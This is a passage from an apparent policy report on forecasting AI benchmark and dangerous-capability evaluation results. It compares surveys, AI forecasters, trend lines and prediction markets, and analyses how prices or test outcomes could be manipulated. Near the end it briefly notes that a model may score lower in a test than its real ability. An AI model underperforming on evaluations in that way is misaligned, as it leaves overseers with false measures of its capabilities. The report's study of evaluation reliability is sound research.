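Of the five tests, forecasters missed by the most on the hacking tasks in Cybench, where the result was 20 points above the median forecast. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and found two likely causes. Some people had called the test hard instead of extending the trend in its scores. Others thought AI developers would avoid reporting high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, but the developers did report them.

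The survey also covered OpenAI's own risk ratings, which are closer to the declarations that trigger safety measures. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium during 2025, and 65% that the rating for model autonomy would. Both did. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and it did too. (OpenAI dropped a fourth rating, for persuasion.) The Brier score for these three medians is:

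(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) ÷ 3 = 0.26

That is slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The accuracy on RE-Bench and FrontierMath didn't carry over to these three questions, though three are far too few to prove that people are bad at forecasting ratings.

Suspicion of OpenAI contributed a little to the forecasting error on the biological and chemical rating. Epoch AI doubts it contributed much, because the same suspicion should have lowered the forecasts for cybersecurity and autonomy. The larger mistake was that many respondents focused on whether a model could devise a novel threat, when OpenAI's definition of "high" also covered meaningful help for people with basic training.

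Contracts still have to allow for a developer not publishing a result, but forecasters in 2025 overestimated how likely this was. A trader who bet against every worrying result, expecting developers to hide bad news, would have lost money on Cybench and on the biological rating. This evidence covers only one year, when companies had commercial reasons to advertise what their models could do. The pattern may not hold for a model whose abilities could delay its release.

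The biological rating rose in the same year that the Active Site trial found no significant benefit from AI. These results are compatible. A developer may raise a rating because it can't rule out a danger, while the trial counted people who finished three difficult tasks. Someone who knew the trial's result in advance might well have put the chance of a higher rating below 30%, which would have been a worse forecast.

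### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, the panel predicted scores on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

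The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks comes from a test with only 15 problems at this level, as a reader's comment on the Institute's article points out. A score of 33% means five correct answers, and 14% means about two. When the panel answered, the leading models had each solved one problem, each a different one, so three were already within reach of some model. The experts' forecast was still too low, but three lucky solutions could account for the difference.

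In April and May 2026, the panel predicted what METR's time horizon would be at the end of the year. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model can complete with a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of December, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

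Benjamin Todd, a writer on the panel, has scored his own forecasts and other people's. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls predicting in August 2025 that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less. Models passed 32% before the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest respondents did much better with less information, expecting 40% by the end of 2025.

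Todd blames two habits for these errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he wasn't sure the faster pace would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about gains in percentage points. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is roughly as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so scores can stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. This matters for dangerous-capability evaluations because developers would most like a warning while scores are still low.

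The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to a problem on that list. Todd, who had considered himself bullish, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

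The Planned Obsolescence post *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores its author's January forecasts of whether AI would manage ten tasks by the end of the year. The forecasts gave AI about an 80% chance on each of five tasks and about 20% on each of five harder ones. By mid-August, AI had clearly completed two of the easier tasks (playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad) and probably a third, making a simple story game. Of the harder tasks, it had arguably done only one, writing a publishable mathematics paper, and it was far from being able to organise a wedding.

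The author concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. Even so, the probabilities look sensible, because a calibrated forecaster would expect AI to complete four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. The author's numerical forecast was worse. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that the best model could then complete five-hour software tasks about half the time, and that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The author raised this to 24 hours in case progress was accelerating, but by early March considered that clearly too low.

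Scoring forecasts early makes them look too low more often than they are. A record score can only rise, so a forecast for December can prove too low by May, but it can't prove too high until December is over. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts, checked halfway through the year, would show some known underestimates and no known overestimates. This hardly explains a forecast of 32% when the score is already 94%, but it matters for the time horizon, where the result in May was still slightly below the median expert's forecast for December.

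### Programmers who thought they were faster

Like the Active Site trial, an experiment with programmers surprised forecasters. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although economists had predicted that it would cut the time per task by 39%, machine-learning experts by 38%, and the programmers themselves by 24%.

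The experts knew the design of the study, the projects involved and how much experience the programmers had with AI. They also had some money at stake, though the payment was forgiving. METR offered up to $50 for a prediction of the time needed without AI divided by the time needed with it, and reduced the payment by the square of the error. A forecast of 39% less time corresponds to a ratio of 1.64, and the result to 0.84:

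$50 × (1 − (1.64 − 0.84)²) = $18

An expert who got even the direction wrong would therefore have kept more than a third of the prize.

Even after the trial, the programmers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Their answers would have been a very unreliable basis for settling a contract, although asking people whether a tool helped is much easier than running an experiment.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had also been in the original study, and 4% less for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR doesn't trust these figures, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One programmer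 finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these selection problems worse. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task took.

METR thinks that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding programmers up more than its data show. The experts' forecast may simply have been too early. A contract on the second trial would have settled on a number that METR calls "likely a bad proxy" for the real effect. To predict that number, traders would have needed to guess both how useful AI was and which programmers would refuse to work without it for a few hours.

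### Why a score can rise without helping people

Benchmark forecasts usually concern the highest score that any model achieves. Developers can try many setups to raise that score, and one good idea from one developer can be enough. A trial reports the average result of particular people using particular models, which rises only when the typical participant does better. Forecasters who base their predictions on the highest benchmark scores will therefore tend to overestimate trial results.

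The average user may also get less out of a model than a skilled tester. METR's article on the Active Site trial describes the trial's result as reflecting both what the models could do and how well people used them. About 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model find what had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues found that the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, errors a novice can't easily notice. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

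Physical work may be a larger obstacle than the users' lack of skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI brought people with limited training in biology up to expert level or beyond on tasks they could do at a computer. Physical work doesn't explain the programmers' results, since they worked entirely on screens, but they were experts in code they had known for years and had less to gain.

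Across these exercises, test scores usually matched or exceeded the median forecast, and clearly fell below it only on SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters overestimated AI's benefit in the two trials with people. The pattern is suggestive, but the test results are not independent. A method that improves a model's reasoning can raise its scores in mathematics, programming and virology together, so a dozen surprises may have only two or three causes. Both trials used models from the first eight months of 2025, and only nine people finished one of them.

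Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory have been too low as well as too high. The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. If people consistently overestimated AI's usefulness, that forecast should have been too high. The respondents did overestimate public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

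These were surveys and panels, so they don't show what a market would have done. Nobody who thought 27% was absurd for the laboratory trial could make money by betting against it, and most of the published results are medians, which give a confident specialist no more weight than anyone else. A market might have corrected some of these errors, or it might have repeated them because the same people brought the same beliefs to it.

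Adding ten points to every forecast to correct the bias would have reduced the average error on the four percentage scores in the AI Digest survey only from 10.1 points to 9.8. It would have halved the error on Cybench and nearly removed it on OSWorld, but made the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath much worse.

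## Markets compared with panels, AI forecasters and trend lines

A health ministry could forecast the result of Harbor's laboratory test without a market by asking a panel of people for probabilities, having an AI program research the question, or extending a line through the scores of earlier models. None of these methods requires a trading ban or legal advice on Regulation 40.11. A market is therefore worth the trouble only if it forecasts better than they do or brings out knowledge that they miss.

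### Combining a panel's answers

Suppose five people put the chance that the model passes at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. The mean is 25%. The median is 20%, and it would stay there if the most worried person said 90% instead of 60%. An organiser who has scored these people before can also give more weight to the better ones. If the person who said 10% has the best record and counts six times as much as each of the others, the result is:

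(5 + 6 × 10 + 20 + 30 + 60) ÷ 10 = 17.5%

Many organisers then extremize the result, which means pushing it away from 50%:

p̂ = p^a ÷ (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

With *a* at 1.5, 17.5% becomes about 9%. The reasoning is that if each of the five panel members has a different reason to doubt that the model will pass, someone who knew all five would be more doubtful than the average member. If they have all read the same technical report, they share only one reason, and extremizing gives it too much weight.

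The organiser has to estimate *a* from past questions. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) used 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for elite ones, after fitting the formula to three seasons of mostly geopolitical forecasts. Forecasters have often underestimated AI test scores, so borrowing those values could halve a probability of a high score that was already too low. Until an organiser has enough AI results to fit *a*, it seems safer to skip this step.

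### Markets against polls

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported the first large experiment to compare markets with polls. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to an order-book market or to a poll in which people stated probabilities and received Brier scores. Over 261 geopolitical events, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll. But polls of teams, whose members could discuss the questions, beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better past accuracy, and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions, when a developer would most want a warning.

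In one season of the same tournament, Atanasov and colleagues also randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to trade on 147 questions through either Hanson's market scoring rule or an order book. The scoring rule gave more accurate prices, especially when a question had few traders or had recently opened. This result is good evidence for using the scoring rule in markets on AI evaluations.

In the final season they compared the scoring rule with team polls. Each method had a large group of ordinary forecasters and a small group who had finished in the top 2% in an earlier season. The Brier scores here run from 0 to 2, so always answering 50% on a yes-or-no question would score 0.50.

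| | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Using elite forecasters improved the score by about 21%. Even a plain average of the elite teams' answers beat the weighted and extremized answers of the ordinary teams. The polls' lead over the markets was much smaller than the gain from using elite forecasters, and a gap that large would appear about one time in eight if the two methods were equally good. The comparison of polls and markets is less rigorous for elite forecasters than for ordinary ones, because many elite forecasters chose which method to use.

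A sponsor should therefore care more about who forecasts than about whether they trade. But finding these elite forecasters took thousands of people and hundreds of questions, and AI evaluations don't generate that many questions. Recruiting people with good forecasting records in other fields is quicker but may not work, since superforecasters predicted several AI benchmark results less accurately than domain experts did. Even the elite market had 122 traders, about ten times the number of people who may have a useful opinion on Harbor's test.

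*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining people's stated beliefs with market prices was more accurate than using prices alone. A sponsor that already has a market could collect these beliefs by asking each trader for a probability before accepting a trade.

### Forecasts from AI programs

An AI forecaster is usually a general language model inside a program that guides it through the research. The system from Cassi AI splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes a forecast by another company, FutureSearch, of whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, came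 with 212 sources and put the probability at 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Half its questions concern data series such as economic statistics, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, which is a weaker finding than showing that they are equally good. The superforecasters had answered only once, in 2024, so the institute had to adjust for differences in difficulty between questions asked two years apart.

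For questions taken from markets and forecasting platforms, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price or crowd forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether 527 entries had improved on it. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. The test puts entries at a slight disadvantage, because ForecastBench scores them against a price ten days newer than the one they saw. But even against the price they saw, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than someone who copied it.

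Nobody will be trading on most AI evaluations, so how well AI forecasters do without a market price matters more than how well they do with one. ForecastBench tests its own basic models both ways. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The best systems have research tools that the basic models lack and may do much better than them without a price, but Dominus found no test that compares the best systems' results with and without one.

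Metaculus prevented copying of its professionals in a tournament in early 2026 by hiding their forecasts from the AI programs. It compared the median forecast of ten professionals with that of the ten best programs on 99 questions (using averages for numerical ones). On a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the programs' score is:

100 × ln(programs' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

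The professionals led by an average of 1.25 points per question, roughly the difference between forecasting 60% and 59.3% for an event that happens. If the two teams were equally good, a lead at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time. In the second quarter of 2025 the lead had been 20 points, roughly the difference between forecasting 60% and 49%. The professionals still looked stronger individually, with nine of the ten scoring higher than every program.

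These questions covered topics such as elections, petrol prices and company filings. Results were weaker in a study of scientific advances. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built a test called CUSP from 4,760 scientific events. GPT-5.4, the newest of six models tested, picked the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time. It was right only 49% of the time about whether a stated advance would happen by a certain date, and no model exceeded 53%. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%. The models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, by an average of nine and a half months for GPT-5.4.

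The yes-or-no questions in CUSP were unusually hard. Many of the false ones were real findings with a detail changed, so answering correctly required predicting the exact result of an experiment on, say, an opioid receptor. Whether a score will pass 12 out of 20 is a simpler question, and forecasters can use earlier scores to answer it. OpenAI has also released much stronger models since GPT-5.4. The late dates are still a concern, because an AI forecaster that predicts advances too late would repeat an error people have often made about AI.

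### Predicting a score from other scores

A statistical forecast doesn't require anyone's opinion. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a few numbers can summarise most of a model's results. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 public models to estimate a small set of underlying abilities, then fitted an S-shaped curve from those abilities to the score on a new task. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that this predicted scores better than the older approach based on model size or training compute.

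Forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet takes one more step, because its general ability is also unknown. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, handled this as follows:

1. Take the models that were the best when they came out, and fit a straight line through their Arena ratings by release date.
2. Using all models, fit an S-shaped curve that converts an Arena rating into a score on the test.
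3. Read the expected rating for a future date off the line, and convert it into a score with the curve.

They checked the method by fitting it to older models and predicting newer models' scores on six tests. The typical error (root mean square) was 9.5 percentage points. It fell to 8.2 when they replaced the Arena rating with a summary of other benchmark scores, and rose to 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates. With either the Arena rating or the benchmark summary, predictions were less accurate when they started from training compute instead of release date.

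In February 2025 the team published forecasts for January 2026. These forecasts can be compared with the AI Digest survey, which asked people about the same tests at about the same time.

| Test | Trend line | Median of the survey | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The trend line was slightly closer than the survey on the first two tests and much worse on the third. For RE-Bench, the trend line included no scores from testers who had worked hard on elicitation, which can raise scores a great deal. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple setup used by Pimpale and colleagues and 62.2% with the best public setup.

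A trend line can also be used to calculate a probability. Suppose a contract had paid out if the best Cybench score reached 70%. That cut-off was 4 points above the forecast of 66%, or 0.42 times the typical error of 9.5 points. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance of reaching it was about 34%, and the chance of scoring 82% or more was about 5%. One miss that large proves little, but the typical error came from question-and-answer tests and may well be too small for hacking tasks.

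Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. A model with capability *C* should get this score on a test with difficulty *D* and slope *α*:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65, and the best models were gaining about 0.55 a year. On an imaginary test with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 3, GPT-5 would score 26% and the best model a year later 65%. Uncertainty in the yearly gain alone would widen the 65% forecast to a range of 57% to 72%. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new test, the scores give little evidence of where the steep part of the curve begins, a weakness that matters for dangerous capabilities. Ho and colleagues think their method therefore makes the newest tests look harder than they are, which would make the forecasts too low.

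Once a model has scores on a few benchmarks, its other scores become easier to predict. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) draws on public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with more than three-quarters of the model-benchmark pairs missing. Its program, BenchPress, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores bunch together, and puts every benchmark on a common scale. It then estimates each missing score from the model's general strength, the benchmark's difficulty, and two factors that reflect which kinds of task the model does better on, and converts the estimate back into a percentage.

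A test of BenchPress on 27 models used only data from models released earlier, plus a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the error because the known scores count as predictions with zero error. For a model with 25 scores, ten of the 25 errors would automatically be zero. Another test avoided this problem by hiding half of each model's scores and measuring the error only on those. Its median error was 4.6 points, but it used data from later models.

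BenchPress is least reliable on benchmarks where models' scores vary widely, few models have results, and no other benchmark gives similar results. A new laboratory test with private scores could easily have all three problems. Harbor could partly fix this by running older models through its test before the contract opens.

Forecasts from compute also have limits. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that they were useful on one benchmark when the largest model in the data had at least about a hundredth of the target model's training compute. A frontier model's developer knows its training compute but outsiders usually don't, so the developer can make a forecast that they can't check.

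### The forecast a market has to beat

A sponsor can compare the market with a trend line by opening the contract at the trend line's probability. Under the market scoring rule, the sponsor then pays only for movement away from that forecast. Suppose the Cybench contract opens at 34 cents, *b* is $100 and traders move the price to 60 cents. If the score reaches the cut-off, the sponsor pays 100 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.34), or about $57. If it doesn't, the sponsor gains about $50. Over many contracts, the sponsor loses money if traders improve on the trend line's forecasts and makes money if they worsen them, in which case it would do better to close the market and use the trend line.

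Accuracy is only one reason to choose a method, and the alternatives differ more in other ways.

| | Market | Human panel | AI forecaster | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per question | Thousands of dollars in subsidy, plus legal work | Hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars | Around $8 | Almost nothing once someone has collected the scores |
| Speed | Days | Days to weeks | Minutes | Seconds |
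| Secrecy | Low, if the price is public | High, if members keep quiet | High, if the sponsor controls the system | High |
| How someone could distort it | Trade at a loss | Recruit or persuade members | Plant misleading web pages | Withhold or inflate published scores |
| Private knowledge | Rewards anyone allowed to trade | Members can share what they know | Only what is in the documents it gets | Only what is in the scores |

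The cost of a panel varies widely because some forecasters work for very little. Returning members of the tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied got $350 in gift certificates for a season of about nine months. At that rate, paying the 139 people in the elite teams cost roughly $360 per question, before staff and travel. Astral Codex Ten estimates that commissioning a panel of superforecasters costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes several weeks.

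A developer has little need for a market on its own model, because it can show its internal results to a few trusted experts or to an AI system on its own computers and ask for a forecast that stays inside the company. Outsiders have a better reason to want a market, because they don't know who is well informed. But the draft contract bars the people who know the most, the staff and contractors of OpenAI and Harbor, from trading. The market could still reward a virologist who has used similar tests, or a researcher at a rival company who has seen a comparable model improve. If there are only three such people and the ministry can find them, it should call them instead of using a market.

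### AI programs as traders

AI programs could make very small markets worthwhile. With *b* at $100, a trader who correctly moves a price from 50 to 80 cents can expect to earn $19.27, which more than covers an $8 forecast. For the trader to break even on that forecast, *b* needs to be only about $42, which limits the sponsor's loss to $29. Covering a day of a virologist's time would raise that limit to about $3,600. Programs can also watch hundreds of contracts at once and correct obvious errors, such as the Gemini contracts whose prices implied that reaching a higher score was more likely than reaching a lower one.

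AI forecasters have had mixed results as traders so far. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. All six lost between 16% and 31%. On Polymarket, where they started a month later and could choose from all the markets, they lost about 1% on average. Purpose-built systems may do far better. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that it couldn't repeat this because it had already taken the easy money. Such trading should make prices more accurate, but it also leaves less profit for later traders.

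Programs that copy the market price do less damage in a market than in a panel. A program whose forecast matches the price has no reason to trade, so a hundred of them leave the price unchanged. In a panel, a hundred copies of an old price would outweigh the forecasts of five experts. The greater danger in a market is that programs independently make the same mistake because they use similar models and read the same web pages. Metaculus found that teams of AI programs stopped improving at about ten members and then got worse, so a market with a hundred programs may contain far fewer than a hundred distinct forecasts.

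Suppose such programs all forecast slow progress and push the price of a high score down to 20 cents. A specialist with better information can profit from their mistake. With *b* at $100, she can raise the price to 60 cents for $69 and will make $110 if the model gets the score. But if the programs discount her trade as an error and sell again, she has to decide how much more money to risk against traders that can trade without rest. To a person reading the market, the 20-cent price would look like broad agreement.

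A sponsor could avoid spending the subsidy on public information by first running several AI forecasters, combining their answers with the trend line, and opening the market at the resulting price. The sponsor should also use models from more than one company, because a market on OpenAI's next evaluation could easily end up with OpenAI's previous model as its main trader. When Metaculus surveyed the makers of the programs in its tournament, the ten highest-ranked respondents who weren't Metaculus staff had all used OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

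## Manipulating the price or the test result

AI programs that share a mistake distort a price by accident, but someone who wants a health ministry to drop a laboratory study might distort it on purpose. Price manipulation means trading to mislead the people who read the price, while outcome manipulation means changing the evaluation result, or its publication, to win a bet. Well-informed traders can profit by correcting a false price. If the test score itself is false, they can only try to predict it, because the contract pays on that score.

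### What a false price costs

Suppose the ministry has announced that it will pay for a study with human participants if the contract on Harbor's test trades at 30 cents or more. The price is 40 cents, which is also the true chance that the model passes. An investor in the developer, who would rather not see the study happen, bets on "no" until the price of "yes" falls to 20 cents. Under the market scoring rule with *b* at $5,000, the investor faces these results:

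Loss if the model passes: 5,000 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.20) = $3,466

Gain if the model fails: 5,000 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.60) = $1,438

Average loss: 0.40 × $3,466 − 0.60 × $1,438 = $523

Anyone who knows that 40 cents was the right price can buy until the price returns to it, and can expect to gain the same $523. The manipulator is in effect paying other people to be better informed. Hanson and Oprea (2009) model this in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*. Their manipulator cares about the price as well as profit, and the other traders don't know what price the manipulator wants. The traders allow for the push they expect on average, so the average target has no effect on prices. Uncertainty about the target makes trading noisier, which gives informed traders more to win. More people then find it worthwhile to become informed, and the price can end up more accurate than it would have been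 without a manipulator.

The argument depends on the extra informed traders. Hanson and Oprea built on a model by the economist Albert Kyle. In its simplest form, *n* equally informed traders remove *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) of the uncertainty about the outcome, however noisy the rest of the trading is, so one trader removes half and three remove three-quarters. If a manipulator arrives and nobody new studies the question, the price gets no more accurate. In Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson accepts that a manipulator's trades move the price if everyone else carries on as before. His claim is about markets where people expect manipulators and prepare for them.

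A market on Harbor's test may not have enough of those people. The $523 would attract a virologist who already knows that 40 cents is right, but not one who first has to spend a day, worth $1,000 to her, reading the protocol. The investor can also move the price again after the virologist restores it. Each time she restores it, she puts another $1,438 at risk, so after ten rounds she has about $14,400 in a bet that she has a 60% chance of losing. The same ten rounds cost the investor about $5,200 on average, which someone with millions in the developer might consider cheap.

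### Laboratory tests

In an early experiment on manipulation, published in 2006, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter paid some traders a bonus that rose with the median price. These manipulators bid higher, but the other traders changed the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market stayed as accurate as one without manipulators. This adjustment is easiest when everybody knows which way the manipulators are pushing. Traders in Harbor's contract might guess that the developer's friends want a low price, but a rival company or a campaigner for stricter rules might want a high one.

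In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues had outsiders forecast an asset's value from its price alone. Seeing the price made their forecasts considerably more accurate. The experimenters then gave some traders a reason to mislead the outsiders. Those traders tried, but the forecasts were no less accurate.

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that manipulators could succeed if they had plenty of money and no aim other than manipulation. Prices in those markets stopped being informative, and people who relied on them made bad forecasts. A company with a product launch at stake looks more like these manipulators than like a trader with a small bonus. Manipulation mainly distorted the prices of completed trades, so unfilled offers in the order book may still have been informative. A market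 that runs only on a scoring rule has no such offers.

An accurate price doesn't help if officials don't believe it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, studied managers who could base their decisions on a market price. The managers made too little use of the price when there were manipulators in the market, and suspicion alone led them to choose worse policies even when there were none. A developer that dislikes a price may therefore be able to undermine it without trading, by persuading the ministry that someone else has rigged the market.

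### Real markets

Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, looked for large trades with no information behind them in American election markets, starting with those on Wall Street between 1880 and 1944. They also placed 15 bets in two linked Iowa markets on the 2000 presidential election. Prices moved but soon returned close to their earlier level.

Past attacks are hard to judge because nobody knows where the price would have gone without them. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, had data on every trade in a market on the winner of the 2012 presidential election, including an apparent attempt at manipulation. But a record of trades can't prove whether a big buyer wanted to move the price or sincerely expected to win. Also, far more people watch presidential markets than would watch a market on a laboratory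 test.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, dealt with the lack of a comparison by running a randomised experiment on Manifold, the site that hosted the disputed ASL-3 question. In 817 markets, many of them about AI, they randomly chose whether to raise the price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 or leave it alone. Their trades opened a 10-point gap between the raised and lowered prices. The gap would have closed if other traders had fully corrected the prices, but it was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

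On average, 27 people had traded in each market before the push, which is much closer to what Harbor's contract might attract than an election is. The correction was weaker in quieter markets:

| | Share of the push undone after a week |
|---|---|
| Fewer traders than the median | 17% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% |
| No trading in the previous day | 19% |
| Some trading in the previous day | 51% |
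| Question not on Metaculus | 23% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. But all three differences are in the direction that Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts. In one simulation, 11 traders had equal amounts of money and beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%. After the price was pushed up 5 points, it recovered only about 40% of the way. Each trader who thought the price was too high bet a little more against it, then stopped because of the risk. When the simulated traders treated the price as evidence and moved their own estimates towards it, the price recovered even less.

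The experiment probably favoured the manipulators in one respect, since Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move. Users could also convert Manifold's currency only into donations to charity at the time, so Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets where users could cash out in dollars. They pushed these prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices seemed to recover faster, but a gap remained on each of the six days with complete data.

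With *b* at $5,000, moving the price from 50 to 54 cents would cost about $417. A larger subsidy raises the manipulator's expected loss and the reward for correcting the price by the same proportion. It also raises the amount a trader must risk to correct the price, which is why Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a manipulated price change of a given size would last longer in a market with more money in it.

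In 2003 the economist Joseph Stiglitz warned that trading in the Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market could create "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm", particularly with few participants. That warning seems sound for a small market on an AI evaluation. The replication markets suggested that trading need only last about a week. Judging by Manifold's record, if a manipulator moved the price modestly on the first day, most of that change would remain on the last. Rasooly and Rozzi traded only once in each market. A manipulator who traded repeatedly could probably have more effect, although a very large jump might look suspicious and lead other traders to correct it.

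### Who can change the result

Changing a test result requires influence over the test. Several people have that influence, and they can change the result through decisions that would look ordinary to outsiders.

| Who | What they decide | How that can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which version testers get, when, for how long and with what information | A weaker version or a short visit lowers the score, and a late one may mean no score before the deadline |
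| Tester | Prompts, the length of each attempt, the marking of borderline answers, when to stop | Less effort lowers the score, and generous marking raises it |
| Leaderboard operator | Who may test privately, and which scores to publish | Companies can discard their weak scores |

Weak elicitation is the simplest way to manipulate the test result. Suppose a model has a 9% chance of completing each of Harbor's 20 tasks on a single attempt. With ten independent attempts at each task, it should complete about 12, and its chance of reaching the cut-off of 12 is about 63%. With five attempts, it should complete between seven and eight, and the chance falls to about 3%. A tester who runs out of time after five attempts could therefore nearly decide the contract's outcome without meaning to. The draft contract requires ten attempts, but the protocol must also fix how long each one may run, because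 otherwise ten very short attempts would meet the requirement. A model may also do worse in a test than it could in real use, which lowers the score without any person intending it.

The developer's choice of version matters just as much. Harbor needs a version that doesn't refuse requests, and only the developer can make one. If the training that removes refusals damages the model's other abilities, Harbor will measure a weaker model than the one a thief would get, and may have no way to tell.

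A developer that controls the date of access could delay the result to avoid losing a bet. Under the draft contract, a trader who has bought "no" for 60 cents loses that money if the score reaches the cut-off, but gets it back if Harbor publishes nothing by the end of September. If the contract instead treated a missing result as "no", the same trader would collect a dollar. The refund rule therefore makes delay less profitable, but doesn't remove the incentive.

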